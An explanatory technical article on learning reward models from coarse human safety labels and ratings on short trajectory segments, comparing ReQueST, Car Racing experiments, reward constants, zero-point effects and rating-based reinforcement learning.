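# Learning Reward Models from Coarse Human Safety Labels on Short Trajectory Segments

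## What does a safety labeller see and say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Each action receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the agent learns to maximise the total. Usually somebody writes the rule that calculates the reward, but it can also be learned from human judgement. People watch short clips of behaviour and mark them using a few labels, such as good, neutral or unsafe, and a model learns to predict those labels. The agent then uses the model's predictions as its reward.

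The label "unsafe" is of interest because an agent that learns only by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the examples of a mobile robot driving into a ditch and an agent sending an embarrassing email to the boss. A person can recognise such mistakes in a clip.

At each step, the agent is in a state, such as the current camera image. It takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. This step, written (s, a, s′), is a transition. A trajectory is a full run of states and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, often 1 to 50 steps. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a run. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions,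 the probabilities of moving between states, and the reward function. A reward model is a learned substitute for R that predicts the reward a person would assign.

Writing R by hand works well for a game like Go but badly for driving a car or controlling a robot arm. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that the writer cannot foresee everything the agent might do in such tasks. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that single actions are hard to score, because it is unclear how much one wrist movement is worth when a robot scrambles eggs, and each action of a driver involves safety, comfort and speed at once. Raising the penalty for danger does not always help. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave a conventional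 agent in a 3D apple-collecting game +1 per apple and −1 for falling off the edge. When they tried penalties of −5 and −10, training failed to converge.

### The racing game

Two of the main studies use the same small video game, Car Racing, from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. The player looks down on a car on a winding road, surrounded by grass. The state is that picture. The action is a set of three numbers for steering, accelerator and brake. Small patches, or tiles, make up the road, and the aim is to visit as many of them as possible without leaving it. The labelling rules are short:

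- driving onto a new tile is good;
- staying on road the car has already visited is neutral;
- touching grass or the kerb is unsafe.

The game also has a hand-written score, useful for grading agents, that gives +10 for a new tile, 0 for visited road and −1 for each step on grass or kerb. One new tile therefore offsets ten steps on the grass. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained DRQV2, a strong conventional algorithm, directly on this score. The agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning and still touched grass afterwards. They attributed the remaining violations to the objective, since the agent had learned to maximise the return rather than minimise time off the road. So even where a reward is easy to write, an agent can score highly and still drive unsafely.

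### On the labeller's screen

The labeller in the 2026 study watched clips from a world model, a simulator trained on recorded runs of the game. The screen showed a frame and the latest action as three numbers, and offered four answers: "New Tile (good)", "Road (neutral)", "Grass/Kerbs (unsafe)" and "Skip query". In one example, the wheel is fully to the right and the car is already on the grass, so the answer is "Grass/Kerbs (unsafe)".

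The other two classes are harder to label because the simulator's imperfect images do not show the tiles clearly. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore had the labeller infer progress from indirect signs. If the accelerator was down and a bend was getting closer, the labeller took the car to be moving forward and labelled the step as a new tile. If the car was on the road but the scene stood still, because the accelerator was up or the brake stayed on, the labeller labelled the step as neutral. The labeller could skip frames that contained artefacts generated by the simulator.

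This makes "good" a less direct observation than "unsafe". The labeller can see grass under the wheels, but has to infer from the controls that the car has reached a new tile, and a car driving forward over road it had already covered could pass the same test. Rahtz and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried the same three labels in their apple game. Eating an apple was good, but no single frame shows it, because the apple is there in one frame and gone in the next, so they had to give their reward model five frames at a time.

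A state can be labelled "unsafe" even if no harm has occurred. In the apple game, the label applied to being near the cliff edge, before any fall. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend the same for any setting with catastrophic states, so for a car beside a cliff, the unsafe states are the ones close to the drop. In Car Racing, the boundary between safe and unsafe is the kerb, because a car on the grass can drive back.

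### How much behaviour one label covers

Researchers often call these three-word judgements "sparse" labels, which can be confusing because a sparse reward in reinforcement learning is normally one that arrives rarely. Here "sparse" mostly means that the labeller has few values to choose from. It doesn't specify how much behaviour each label covers. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 steps and touches the grass on steps 30 to 33.

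Suppose an agent is on the grass for four of the first 50 steps of a 1,000-step run and on the road for the rest. With *step labels*, the labeller judges every transition, marking those four steps "unsafe" and the others "good" or "neutral", so the record shows exactly which steps were unsafe. With *segment labels*, the labeller gives one verdict per clip. If the clips are 50 steps long, the run gets 20 verdicts, and the first is "unsafe" even though 46 of its 50 steps were on the road. With a *trajectory label*, the labeller gives one verdict on all 1,000 steps.

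Du and colleagues divide a run of H steps into m equal segments, each H/m steps long, with feedback at the end of each. Setting m = H gives feedback at every step, and m = 1 gives one verdict on the whole run. Their example of a value in between is a person giving a thumbs up or down to each part of a drive, such as crossing an intersection, reversing or parking. They argue that such segments are easier to judge than either a single action or an entire journey. However, a person or an algorithm must later work out which steps led to the verdict.

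In the 2026 study, the labeller worked through clips but gave coarse labels to individual steps, using the clip as context. Each 50-step clip yielded 49 labels, at an average of 1.66 seconds per label, or about 80 seconds per clip. ReQueST, the earlier method by Reddy and colleagues that the study builds on, also labels individual steps in this way. Results from either are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would learn from a single one-word label per clip.

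### From critiques to three classes

The three classes come from an earlier two-class scheme. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum proposed that a robot should show a person a trajectory and ask for a critique. The person cuts the trajectory into parts and labels each one good or bad, and every state-action pair inherits the label of its part. In their experiments on small grid mazes, an 8-step trajectory needed about two cuts on average and produced eight labels.

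"Good" had a strict meaning in this scheme: the action was one of the best available in that state. The algorithm kept a range of candidate reward functions and asked of each one how well it explained the critique. For a candidate R, the probability that an action a in state s earns the label "good" is

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{Z}$$

and the probability of "bad" is one minus that. Q(s, a) is the total future reward, under R, of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions on offer. The constant α expresses trust in the labeller: a high value treats each label as near-certain evidence, a low one allows for slips. Multiplying these probabilities over all the labelled steps gives the weight of evidence for R, and candidates that fit the critiques badly drop out of favour.

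Critiques appeal to labellers because they require a person only to recognise good behaviour, not to perform it, as Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) observe in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Demonstrations can also be ambiguous. If somebody places a vase in the middle of a table, the robot cannot tell whether the vase must be in the centre, can be anywhere on the table, or must be above the cup. With a critique, the labeller can directly mark a placement as bad.

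It is less clear how much labour critiques save. Cui and Niekum counted a cut, a label and a demonstrated action as one unit of effort each, and by that measure their method beat an older one that asked for the correct action in isolated states. When compared per round of questions, the older method was ahead early on in the more complex mazes. The "expert" was always a program that already knew the true reward, so the experiments didn't test the assumption that a cut takes a person as much effort as a demonstrated action.

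Reddy and colleagues cite Cui and Niekum's work as the model for their own classes, but they add a neutral class and have the labeller judge every transition separately instead of dividing the trajectory into segments. The labels also have different meanings. If a car sits still on road it has already visited, Cui and Niekum's standard makes the action bad because driving on would have been better. The three-class standard makes it neutral because the car gained nothing but nothing went wrong. The neutral class lets a labeller reserve "unsafe" for danger rather than also using it for delay. Each class has a fixed reward value, so the predicted labels can be converted into a reward for an agent to maximise.

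Labellers can give other kinds of judgement instead. In a comparison, they say which of two segments is better. In a rating, they place one segment on an ordered scale, such as bad, neutral, good. In a reward sketch, they use the mouse to draw a curve along a clip's timeline, showing how much reward, between −1 and 1, each moment deserves. Sketching a 50-step clip took about 90 seconds in Rahtz and colleagues' study, close to the roughly 80 seconds for step labels in Car Racing, though the games and labellers differed.

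| Study | What the labeller judges | Answers on offer | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Niekum | parts of a trajectory, between cuts the labeller chooses | good, bad | simulated expert |
| Reddy and colleagues | each step | good, neutral, unsafe | simulated user |
| Rahtz and colleagues, main method | each moment of a 50-step clip | a curve from −1 to 1 | human contractors |
| Du and colleagues | each of m equal segments | thumbs up or down, or a total score | mathematical model |
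| Kazantzidis and colleagues, coarse labels | each step of a 50-step clip | good, neutral, unsafe, skip | a person |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues, comparisons with safety reasons | each 20-step clip, then the pair | safe or not, then which is better | a person |

The last row also includes a separate segment label. Before giving a preference, the labeller answers yes or no to whether each clip is safe, and each answer applies to all 20 steps of the clip.

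### The set-up of the 2026 study

Kazantzidis and colleagues played 600 runs of Car Racing themselves, mostly driving carefully but sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and trained the world model on the recordings. People then judged clips generated by the world model, and a reward model learned from their judgments. The test drives took place in the actual game. The agent used the world model to simulate 15 possible action sequences, scored each with the reward model, carried out the first four actions of the best one, and then planned again.

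The study compares several ways of getting the reward. ReQueST and DROS both use the three coarse labels, but an optimisation procedure generates the clips for ReQueST, while a person produces them for DROS by driving in the simulator. DROP uses comparisons, and DROPe also allows "equally good" as an answer. DROPJ adds the question about safety. DRQV2, the conventional algorithm, trains on the hand-written score and serves as an upper bound on performance.

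Each trained agent drove 10 trials, each on a new random track. Performance is the return under the hand-written score, which was not given to the learned reward models. DRQV2 averaged about 2,800. Safety is the grass rate, the share of a run's 1,000 steps that the car spends on grass or kerb. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues use the same two measures in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the shorter conference version of the work. They explain that a program could not replace the labeller because the game's scoring rule applies to the real game, while the clips come from an imperfect copy of it.

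Kazantzidis and colleagues don't say how many people gave the coarse labels, but their references to "the user" and later "the original labeller" suggest it was one person. A second labeller repeated some of the plain comparisons and all 600 comparisons with safety reasons, but they report no such check for the coarse labels of good, neutral and unsafe. The 10 trials therefore measure how much an agent's driving varies from track to track, but not how much it would change with a different labeller.

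## How does a classifier turn labels into rewards?

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs numerical rewards, but the labels are words. ReQueST, the method by Reddy and colleagues, converts them in two stages. First, a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, estimates how likely a person is to call a given transition good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST then uses a fixed number for each class to convert those probabilities into a reward. The researcher chooses these numbers, and a different choice can produce a very different driver from the same labels.

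### From labels to probabilities

The training data is a list of transitions, each with the label c that a person gave it. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a transition (s, a, s′) and outputs three probabilities that add up to one. In Car Racing, the world model compresses each frame into 32 numbers and keeps another 256 as a memory of earlier frames, and the classifier receives both instead of the raw picture. Reddy and colleagues include the memory because one frame does not show the full state of the game.

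Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a data set D and network weights θ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a,s',c)\in D} \log p_\theta(c \mid s,a,s')$$

Each term in the loss is large when the network gave a low probability to the label the person chose. If that label is "unsafe", the step adds about 2.3 to the loss when the network gave it a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 when the network gave it 90%. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss, which is the same as maximizing the probability of the observed labels.

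ReQueST trains four such networks. All four learn from the same labels and differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The method then averages their probabilities:

$$p(c \mid s,a,s') = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_{\theta_i}(c \mid s,a,s')$$

The reward is the sum over the classes of this probability times the constant for the class:

$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c \,\in\, \{\text{good, neutral, unsafe}\}} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

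The reward is therefore an expected value, the average of the class constants weighted by the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier is certain of a class, the transition gets exactly that class's constant. Reddy and colleagues require only that the constant for "unsafe" be no higher than the one for "neutral", and the one for "neutral" no higher than the one for "good".

The reward constants don't appear in the classifier's loss, so a researcher who finds the trained agent too reckless or too timid can change them without relabelling clips or retraining the classifier. In ReQueST, however, the constants can still affect which clips are labelled, because the method uses predicted rewards to choose some of them.

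### Two published sets of constants

Reddy and colleagues tried the method on a navigation task as well as Car Racing. The agent is a point that moves around a square and has to reach a goal region without entering a trap. A step is good if it ends inside the goal, unsafe if it ends inside the trap, and neutral anywhere else. To keep the agent away from the trap, they made the penalty ten times the bonus. In Car Racing they did the opposite, because they wanted a driver that wasn't "overly conservative".

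| | Navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | −10 | −1 |
| Reward if 90% good, 10% unsafe | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Chance of "unsafe" at which the step is worth the same as a neutral one | 9.1% | 90.9% |

The fourth row applies both sets of constants to the same prediction. With the navigation constants, the reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, slightly worse than a neutral step, so the agent would do better to stay still. With the Car Racing constants, the reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, close to the 10 for a new tile predicted with certainty.

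The last row comes from asking when a gamble between "good" and "unsafe" is worth exactly as much as a neutral step. Since "neutral" is zero in both sets, the condition is

$$p_{\text{good}}\,R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}\,R_{\text{unsafe}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}} = \frac{-R_{\text{unsafe}}}{R_{\text{good}}}$$

In navigation, a step is worth taking only if the odds of "good" are better than 10 to 1, because one unsafe step cancels ten good ones. In Car Racing, odds of 1 to 10 are enough, because one new tile makes up for ten steps on the grass.

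Suppose the car is approaching a bend and the agent is choosing between two 25-step plans. If it slows down and stays on the road, it reaches two new tiles, and the other 23 steps are neutral. If it cuts the corner, it reaches three new tiles but spends five steps on the grass. With the Car Racing constants, the careful plan scores 20 and the shortcut scores 25, so the agent drives over the grass. With the navigation constants, the scores are 2 and −47, so it stays on the road. The classifier recognises the grass as unsafe in both cases and can be perfectly accurate.

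The 2026 study by Kazantzidis and colleagues kept the Car Racing constants and the four networks. The constants match the game's hand-written score, so the coarse-label agents got the same trade-off between progress and safety without training on that score. The study lists no other constants for coarse labels, so it can't show how much of these agents' time on the grass was due to the labels and how much to a penalty of only −1.

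### What no labeller said

An "unsafe" label doesn't record how bad a step was, so a wheel on the kerb and a car spinning in the middle of a field both get −1. Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, where a single "unsafe" class would give a collision the same penalty as briefly touching the grass.

The predicted reward varies within a class according to how recognisable the danger is, not how severe it is. The classifier might score a wheel on the kerb as 60% unsafe and 40% neutral, for a reward of −0.6, and a car deep in the grass as 99% unsafe, for about −0.99. A serious hazard that is hard to see in a small, blurry picture would get a mild penalty.

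Because the constants apply to every step, the penalty for unsafe behavior also grows with its duration. A car that crosses a patch of grass in two steps loses 2 points, and one that takes eight steps loses 8, even if the faster crossing was more dangerous. An accident that lasts one step receives one penalty, however bad it is. To penalize a brief catastrophe more heavily, a researcher has to give it a larger constant or have people label the behavior leading up to it as unsafe too.

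The balance between the reward for progress and the penalty for grass also depends on how often people use each label. The conventional algorithm's return of about 2,800 means it reached at least 280 new tiles in 1,000 steps, or roughly one every three or four steps. But the labeller in the 2026 study often inferred a new tile from forward movement. If the classifier learned to label nearly every forward step "good", the agent would receive +10 several times per tile, which would make the reward for progress even larger, relative to the penalty for grass, than the constants suggest.

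### Where zero lies

Both published sets give a neutral step a reward of 0. Whether that matters depends on whether the agent's behaviour can change the length of a run. Suppose a researcher adds the same number k to every reward. If a run lasts T steps, its return becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_t + k\right) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t + kT$$

If T is the same for every course of action, each one gains kT, and the best one stays the best. If some end the run early, they receive k on fewer steps, and the ranking can change.

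The table covers a version of the navigation task in which a run ends when the agent enters the goal or the trap, or after 100 steps. It gives the return for three kinds of behaviour, first under the navigation constants and then with 1 added to or subtracted from every reward.

| Behaviour | Constants 1, 0, −10 | 1 added | 1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 20 | **1** | 21 | −19 |
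| Wander for 100 steps | 0 | **100** | −100 |
| Enter the trap at step 5 | −10 | −5 | **−15** |

The gaps between "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" are the same in all three columns, but the agent's best behavior changes. With the original constants, its best option is to go to the goal. When every reward is 1 higher, the agent gains a point for each step of wandering, and reaching the goal only stops those gains. When every reward is 1 lower, it loses points by wandering, and the quickest way to stop the losses is to enter the trap.

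It is easy to make the mistake of coding "bad", "neutral" and "good" as 1, 2 and 3, as on a questionnaire, which gives every step a positive reward, including the bad ones.

People who give rewards directly also tend to set zero too low. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts of each. The trainers of eight Tetris agents gave mostly positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

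That generosity causes trouble if the agent can return to an earlier state. Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour whose rewards add up to more than zero a positive circuit. An agent that values all future rewards equally can earn an unlimited total by repeating the loop, so it does best never to reach a goal that ends the run, however large the reward for getting there. Discounting weakens this effect by multiplying the reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. But when γ is 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is still worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may exceed anything a trainer offers for finishing.

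Knox and Stone tested this with reward models learned from the 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car. For each model, they trained new agents with a range of discount factors and stopped any attempt after 400 steps. With γ = 1, the agents had the worst possible performance under all 19 models, and with γ = 0.99 under 18 of them. Although the agents with γ = 1 failed at the task the trainers wanted done, each collected more predicted reward than the agent trained on the same model with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward.

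The trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, so they might have given different rewards to agents that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, people therefore trained a simulated robot in a small maze while it was already using its assigned discount factor. Success again fell as γ rose, although the trainers with far-sighted robots adapted. Among the 42 participants in the analysis, most of those in the groups with γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more negative than positive reward. One trainer with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked.

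An agent with γ = 0 avoids the problem, but it can't plan towards a distant goal, so the trainer has to approve or correct each move. Knox and Stone found a better remedy. In another version of the maze, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and the rewards continued, so the robot no longer lost future rewards by finishing. Performance was then generally high for any γ below 1. The remedy was less reliable with algorithms that updated their estimates mainly for states near the agent, as many practical algorithms do. With those algorithms, positive reward caused problems even when reaching the goal didn't end the task.

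These trainers pressed keys for +1 and −1 rather than choosing among three labels. A neutral class with a constant of 0 should help, since it gives people a label for harmless behaviour that achieves nothing. The ReQueST experiments don't show whether it does, because their agents compare plans of equal length, and adding a constant to every reward would not change which plan they choose. The plans were 500 steps long in navigation and 50 in Car Racing for Reddy and colleagues, and 25 for the coarse-label agents of Kazantzidis and colleagues.

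The two published sets are also more alike than they look, because adding the same number to every constant doesn't change which plan a fixed-length planner prefers. Adding 9 to each of the navigation constants gives 10, 9 and −1, which differs from the Car Racing set only in the value of "neutral". That value is 10/11 of the way from "unsafe" to "good" in navigation and 1/11 of the way in Car Racing. Choosing between the sets therefore means deciding whether harmless inaction should count as nearly as good as success or nearly as bad as danger, and the labeller has no way to express a view on that.

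### Predicting the number directly

Reddy and colleagues mention regression as a simpler alternative, in which a network predicts the reward itself. With coarse labels, that means replacing each label with its constant and training the network to minimise the squared error. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the target values, and for a given transition that average is

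$$\mathbb{E}[R_c \mid s,a,s'] = \sum_c p(c \mid s,a,s')\,R_c$$

This is the classifier's formula again. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two methods would give the same reward.

Unlike classification, regression builds the constants into the training, so changing them means training again. It also loses information. With the navigation constants, a prediction of 0 could mean that the step is certainly neutral, or that it has a 1 in 11 chance of being in the trap and is otherwise in the goal. A classifier gives these cases different outputs, so a designer can forbid any step with more than, say, a 5% chance of being unsafe. Because regression squares the error, a few steps with a target of −10 can also dominate the training of a network whose other targets are 0 and 1.

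Regression makes more sense when people give graded values. Rahtz and colleagues trained their main reward model by regression on the curves that contractors drew along each clip, and compared it with a classifier trained on the three coarse labels. In the cliff-edge version of the apple game, the agent trained on curves ate two of the three apples on average. The agent trained on labels ate barely one, about the same as an agent moving at random.

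Rahtz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of examples. "Good" meant eating an apple, and only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed this. A curve is informative even when the agent never reaches an apple, because the contractors drew it higher as the agent got closer. Rahtz and colleagues also suspected that the labels made it harder to generate useful new clips, since small changes to the agent's actions would rarely change the predicted class. They couldn't check this because their label-based reward models were too poor.

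With these curves, the agent would do best to walk up to an apple and stand there, because being near an apple earned a high reward and eating it made the apple disappear. Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change which plan was best, because the agent compared plans that were all 100 steps long. Rahtz and colleagues instead wrote a rule by hand that added 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which suggested that the agent had just eaten an apple.

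This makes the comparison harder to interpret. They say they did not apply the bonus to the baselines, which include the agent trained on labels. The successful agent therefore had both richer feedback and a large hand-written reward for the same event that the other agent had to learn about from about ten examples. The result is good evidence that a three-class reward fails when the good class is very rare. It is weaker evidence about coarse labels in a game like Car Racing, where a competent driver reaches a new tile every few steps.

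Rare events can be a problem for regression too. When training on the curves, Rahtz and colleagues filled 40% of each batch with moments close to an apple, 30% with moments close to a hazard and 30% with everything else, so that common, uneventful moments wouldn't dominate training. Even so, they found that a reward model's error on held-out curves predicted the agent's performance relatively poorly.

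### Success classifiers

Many robot tasks have only two natural labels, success and failure. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability p that a state counts as a success. Using p as the reward is a special case of the three-class formula, with one class removed and constants of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward can also be the logarithm of p or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

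| Probability of success | Reward = p | Reward = log p | Reward = log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

The probability p, its logarithm and its log-odds all rise with p, so they rank single states identically. They can still produce different behaviour, because an agent adds up rewards over many steps and the three rewards are zero at different values of p. The probability is never negative, so a robot can collect more reward by delaying success. If success ends the run, a robot that hovers at 90% for 100 steps collects 90 points, while one that finishes in ten steps collects at most 10. The logarithm is never positive, so every step with p below 1 lowers the total, which gives the robot a reason to finish quickly, or to fail quickly if failure also ends the run. With log-odds, the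 robot gains by staying in states the classifier puts above 50% and leaving those below.

The conversions also reward confidence differently. Raising the classifier's output from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to the probability but 2.4 to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Compared with an agent that maximises the probability, one that maximises the log-odds gains more from finding states that push the output close to 100%, whether or not the task is complete.

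Even the mix of examples in the training data can move the zero point. By Bayes' rule, a well-trained classifier's log-odds for a state s are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{success}\mid s)}{p(\text{failure}\mid s)} = \log\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})}{p(s\mid\text{failure})} + \log\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{failure}}}$$

where the N are the numbers of examples of each kind. Doubling the success examples by including every one of them twice adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the reward of every state. Over a fixed number of steps this is harmless. If runs can end early, a bookkeeping decision about the training set can change which behaviour is best.

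A similar unknown constant turns up in a method that learns rewards from demonstrations. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, start from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. Here the classifier has to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own. It gives the probability that a step came from the expert as

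$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take that action, and f combines the learned reward with an estimate of how promising each state is. Rearranging gives log-odds of f − log π(a | s), so the training that separates expert from agent also produces a reward. When the true reward depends only on the state, the method can recover it for the states in the demonstrations, but only up to a constant.

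Netanyahu and colleagues add yes-or-no labels because one demonstration leaves the goal ambiguous. If a person places a triangle between a circle and a square, the goal might be to put it near both, or just to the left of one of them. Their system guesses which relationships matter and creates a new arrangement that fits the guess. A person then answers whether the arrangement is acceptable, and the system uses the answer to refine the reward. In tests with simulated and human respondents, the method generalised to new layouts better than earlier methods and needed fewer questions.

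Such labels suit tasks in which only the result matters. They leave out a lot that matters for safety, because "not acceptable" covers both a harmless near miss and a broken vase. They also don't cover the route, so a robot that knocks something over on the way to an acceptable final arrangement still gets the full reward. The third class in ReQueST addresses the first problem and labelling every step addresses the second, but somebody then has to choose a reward value for "unsafe".

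### When the four networks disagree

ReQueST uses disagreement among its four networks to choose clips for labelling, but the reward depends only on their average prediction. Because the formula is a weighted sum, averaging the probabilities first gives the same result as averaging four separate rewards. An average 10% chance of "unsafe" can mean that all four networks predict 10%, or that three predict zero and one predicts 40%. If the rest of the probability is on "good", the navigation constants give a reward of −0.1 in both cases.

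A pessimistic agent would use the lowest of the four rewards instead. This changes nothing when the networks agree. If one network gives the penalized class a 40% probability, however, its reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, and the agent stays well away. A milder version subtracts some multiple of the spread from the average. With the Car Racing constants, though, the penalty is so small that even the lowest reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6, still far better than a neutral step.

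Lowering the reward wherever the networks disagree can also create a zero-point problem. Unfamiliar states then give less reward, so if a run can end early, the agent may get the most total reward by ending it before reaching them.

This protection depends on the four networks disagreeing when they are wrong. They learn from the same labels, so if a kind of danger is missing from the data, all four may confidently make the same mistake. Reddy and colleagues say that uncertainty is hard to estimate for neural reward models, and that the estimates are inaccurate early in training, when the agent has the fewest labels.

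## Can the reward values be learned from ordered ratings?

In ReQueST, the researcher sets the penalty for an unsafe step. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to fix a reward for any class. A person rates whole clips, and a reward model learns a reward for every step so that clips with higher ratings have higher total rewards.

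### From step rewards to a rating

The reward model is a neural network that gives each step a number r̂(s, a). The predicted return of a segment σ with T steps is the discounted sum of those numbers:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

This sum could be any size, so the method rescales it using the lowest and highest predicted returns in the set X of rated segments:

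$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min_{X}\hat R}{\max_{X}\hat R - \min_{X}\hat R}$$

The segment with the lowest predicted return now scores 0 and the one with the highest scores 1. Boundaries divide this range among n classes, numbered from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best. Class i runs from B_i to B_{i+1}, with B_0 = 0 and B_n = 1. The predicted probability that the person gives the segment rating i is

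$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{j+1})}}$$

If the return lies inside class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. It is zero or negative for every other class, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. A low value of the sharpness constant k makes the probabilities change gradually around a boundary, which allows for careless ratings.

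For example, with three classes, boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and a sharpness of 30, a segment at 0.5 has exponents of −3 for bad, 1.2 for neutral and −3 for good. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^−3 is about 0.05, the probability of neutral is 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.97.

| Scaled return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
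| 0.5 | 1.5% | 97% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the ratings:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{\sigma\in X} \log Q_\sigma(c_\sigma)$$

where c_σ is the rating the person gave. ReQueST uses the same kind of loss, but its network outputs three separate probabilities for a step. Here all the probabilities for a segment follow from one number, its return.

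### Setting the boundaries by counting

White and colleagues place the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the person assigned to it. Suppose the person rated 20 segments bad, 50 neutral and 30 good. The method sorts the 100 scaled returns from lowest to highest and puts the first boundary midway between the 20th and the 21st. If those are 0.28 and 0.32, the boundary is 0.3. The second boundary lies midway between the 70th and the 71st.

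The boundaries only have to put as many segments in each class as the person did. Early in training, the 20 segments below the first boundary may include several that the person called good, and the loss moves them up. White and colleagues chose this rule because people differ in how freely they use each class. If a stricter person calls 40 of the same segments bad, the first boundary moves to the gap between the 40th and the 41st.

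### Which values the ratings determine

Ratings can produce a much heavier penalty than a researcher might choose. A good driver in Car Racing reaches about 14 new tiles in 50 steps. Suppose a labeller rates any 50-step clip with grass in it as bad, and a clip of a car standing still on the road as neutral. To fit both ratings, the reward model has to penalize one step on the grass by more than the reward for 14 tiles. Otherwise, a fast clip with a single step on the grass would have a higher return than the clip of the stationary car. The Car Racing constants set the penalty for a step on the grass at a tenth of the reward for one tile.

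That follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment. White and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots learning to move, where a low rating meant that the robot moved poorly, not that it did something dangerous.

The ratings don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, because when segments have equal length, the rescaling cancels any number added to the reward at every step. As with the fixed constants, the zero point can determine whether an agent prefers to end a run early, and here it depends on incidental details of training.

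The formula is also biased towards equal gaps between classes, so a researcher who adopts this method to avoid choosing the reward values still accepts an assumption about their spacing. Suppose the reward model could give every segment in a class the same return. With a sharpness of 30, the loss would be lowest with neutral about halfway between bad and good, where a neutral segment has a 99% probability of being labelled neutral. The navigation constants put neutral 10/11 of the way from bad to good, where that probability is 68%. Real segments share steps and vary within a class, so the learned spacing can differ.

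### How many classes?

In the 2024 study by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using every number of classes from 2 to 8, with three training runs for each. The agents did better with 3 to 7 classes than with 2 or 8. White and colleagues suggest that a person can't attach a clear meaning to each of eight classes and so rates less consistently. With only three runs per setting and one rater, who knew the method, the experiment can't establish the best number of classes.

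White and colleagues also ran simulated tests in which a program rated segments by their true reward, using classes of equal width. More classes produced better agents on Walker, a two-legged robot, but worse agents on Quadruped, a four-legged one. They suspected that the equal widths caused the worse results, because a robot that rarely earns high reward would leave the upper classes almost empty.

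Later results from the same group conflict on whether more rating classes help. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) reran the original method as a baseline, and the method's average return on Quadruped fell from 454 with three classes to 200 with six. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025), six classes beat two on the same robot at all five values of sharpness k tested, for instance by 478 to 149 when k was 1, although the results varied widely between runs.

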